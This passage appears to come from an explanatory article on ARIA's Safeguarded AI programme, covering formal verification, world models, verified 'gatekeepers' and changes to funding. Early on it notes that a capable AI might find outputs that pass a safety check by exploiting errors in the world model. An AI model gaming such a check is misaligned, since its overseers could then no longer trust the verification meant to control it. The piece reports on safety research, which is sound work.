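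Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic. They think it reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible, because an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover every possible course of events. The argument also doesn't apply to slow accidents, which require no plan.

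As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. A more capable AI may also be better at finding outputs that pass the check because the world model is wrong, just as planners exploit errors in learned models.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began under Dalrymple's direction. The original thesis, from early 2024, described a plan to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in safety-critical fields, in the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

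In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme's work because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The May 2026 thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

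Dalrymple's views have changed too. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes a move, announced in April 2026, away from formal verification and towards aligning the AI systems themselves. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than expected, but still puts the existential risk from AI at 5 per cent at least.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a current call worth £20 million in total. ARIA plans to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. HACMS, an American defence research programme, set a precedent with verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

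These projects will test whether proofs about software hold up against attackers, but not whether a world model can cover a harm that takes years to develop, because the proofs concern only the software itself. Some earlier work on physical applications continues, including a project whose researchers have interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. A drug shortage can take months to develop, but a short guarantee might cover this kind of slow harm because planners can measure stocks and delivery times and can often still reorder or reroute supplies.
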